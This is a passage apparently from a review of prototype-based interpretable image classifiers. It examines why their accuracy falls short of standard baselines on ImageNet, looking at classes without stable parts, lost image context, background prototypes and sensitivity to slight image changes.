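A small pool of shared prototypes also doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Davoodi and colleagues kept only the ten most active prototypes for each bird photograph and checked whether the model's prediction stayed the same. ProtoPool's prediction stayed the same for only 12% of the photographs, and for 39% when they kept 100 of its 202 prototypes.

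### Classes without stable parts

ImageNet classes such as restaurants have no fixed parts that prototypes could match, unlike birds or cars. If this caused the larger gap on ImageNet, the gap should be smaller on classes that do have such parts. PartImageNet, whose 158 classes all have annotated parts, gives a partial test. On frozen DINOv2, PIP-Net loses 1.8 points there and ProtoQuant 1.5, about the same as the 1.8 and 1.9 they lose on 196 classes of car. So a mix of different objects with stable parts doesn't noticeably widen the gap. Neither model has a published ImageNet score on this backbone, so these losses can't be compared with those on the rest of ImageNet.

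DisParQ's accuracy gap is about the same on PartImageNet (0.1), ImageNet (0.2) and Places365 (0.1), although the scenes in Places365 have no standard set of parts. This is weak evidence about ProtoPNet-style models, because DisParQ's decoder uses the whole layout of the image and can use a patch of sky or floor without matching it to a part of any class.

Prototypes on ImageNet may also be useful without being specific to one class. In an example from Janusz and colleagues, the prototypes that matter for a photograph of a daisy also match patches from several other classes. Sharing prototypes this way would let a model represent varied classes with the same visual elements. One example doesn't show how often this happens or how much accuracy it preserves.

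### Loss of context

Keeping only the strongest match for each prototype may reduce accuracy more on ImageNet, where the rest of the image can help identify the object. A snowy slope, for example, makes a ski more likely. Published results give only indirect evidence on this.

In InfoDisent's own bird results, the model does better against its baseline on full photographs than on cropped ones, by 1.0 to 1.6 points with all three backbones. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that discards context, since full photographs contain more of it. The evidence is weak, though, because the full-image baselines probably come from an earlier paper.

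When Schlinge and colleagues removed ProtoPNet's background prototypes, its accuracy fell by 1.1 points on birds and 0.8 on cars. They conclude that these prototypes still play a significant role in classification, but the drops are about as large as the variation between runs. On NICO, where the test backgrounds are new, removing the prototypes barely changed accuracy.

Janusz and colleagues test how easily small changes to a photograph disturb the prototypes by reporting accuracy on birds before and after slight modifications. InfoDisent with a vision transformer fell from 83.7% to 67.2%, while ProtoQuant fell from 85.2% to 84.9% with DeiT-Small and from 87.9% to 86.2% with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Both methods keep only extreme values from the image, so discarding context can't by itself explain the difference. A single unusual patch may dominate InfoDisent's dot products more easily than ProtoQuant's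 scores, which can't exceed 1. ImageNet's varied photographs probably contain more such patches than bird pictures do, which would fit InfoDisent's much larger loss on ImageNet. Testing an ordinary network with the same modifications, on both birds and ImageNet, would show how much of this fragility comes from the prototypes.
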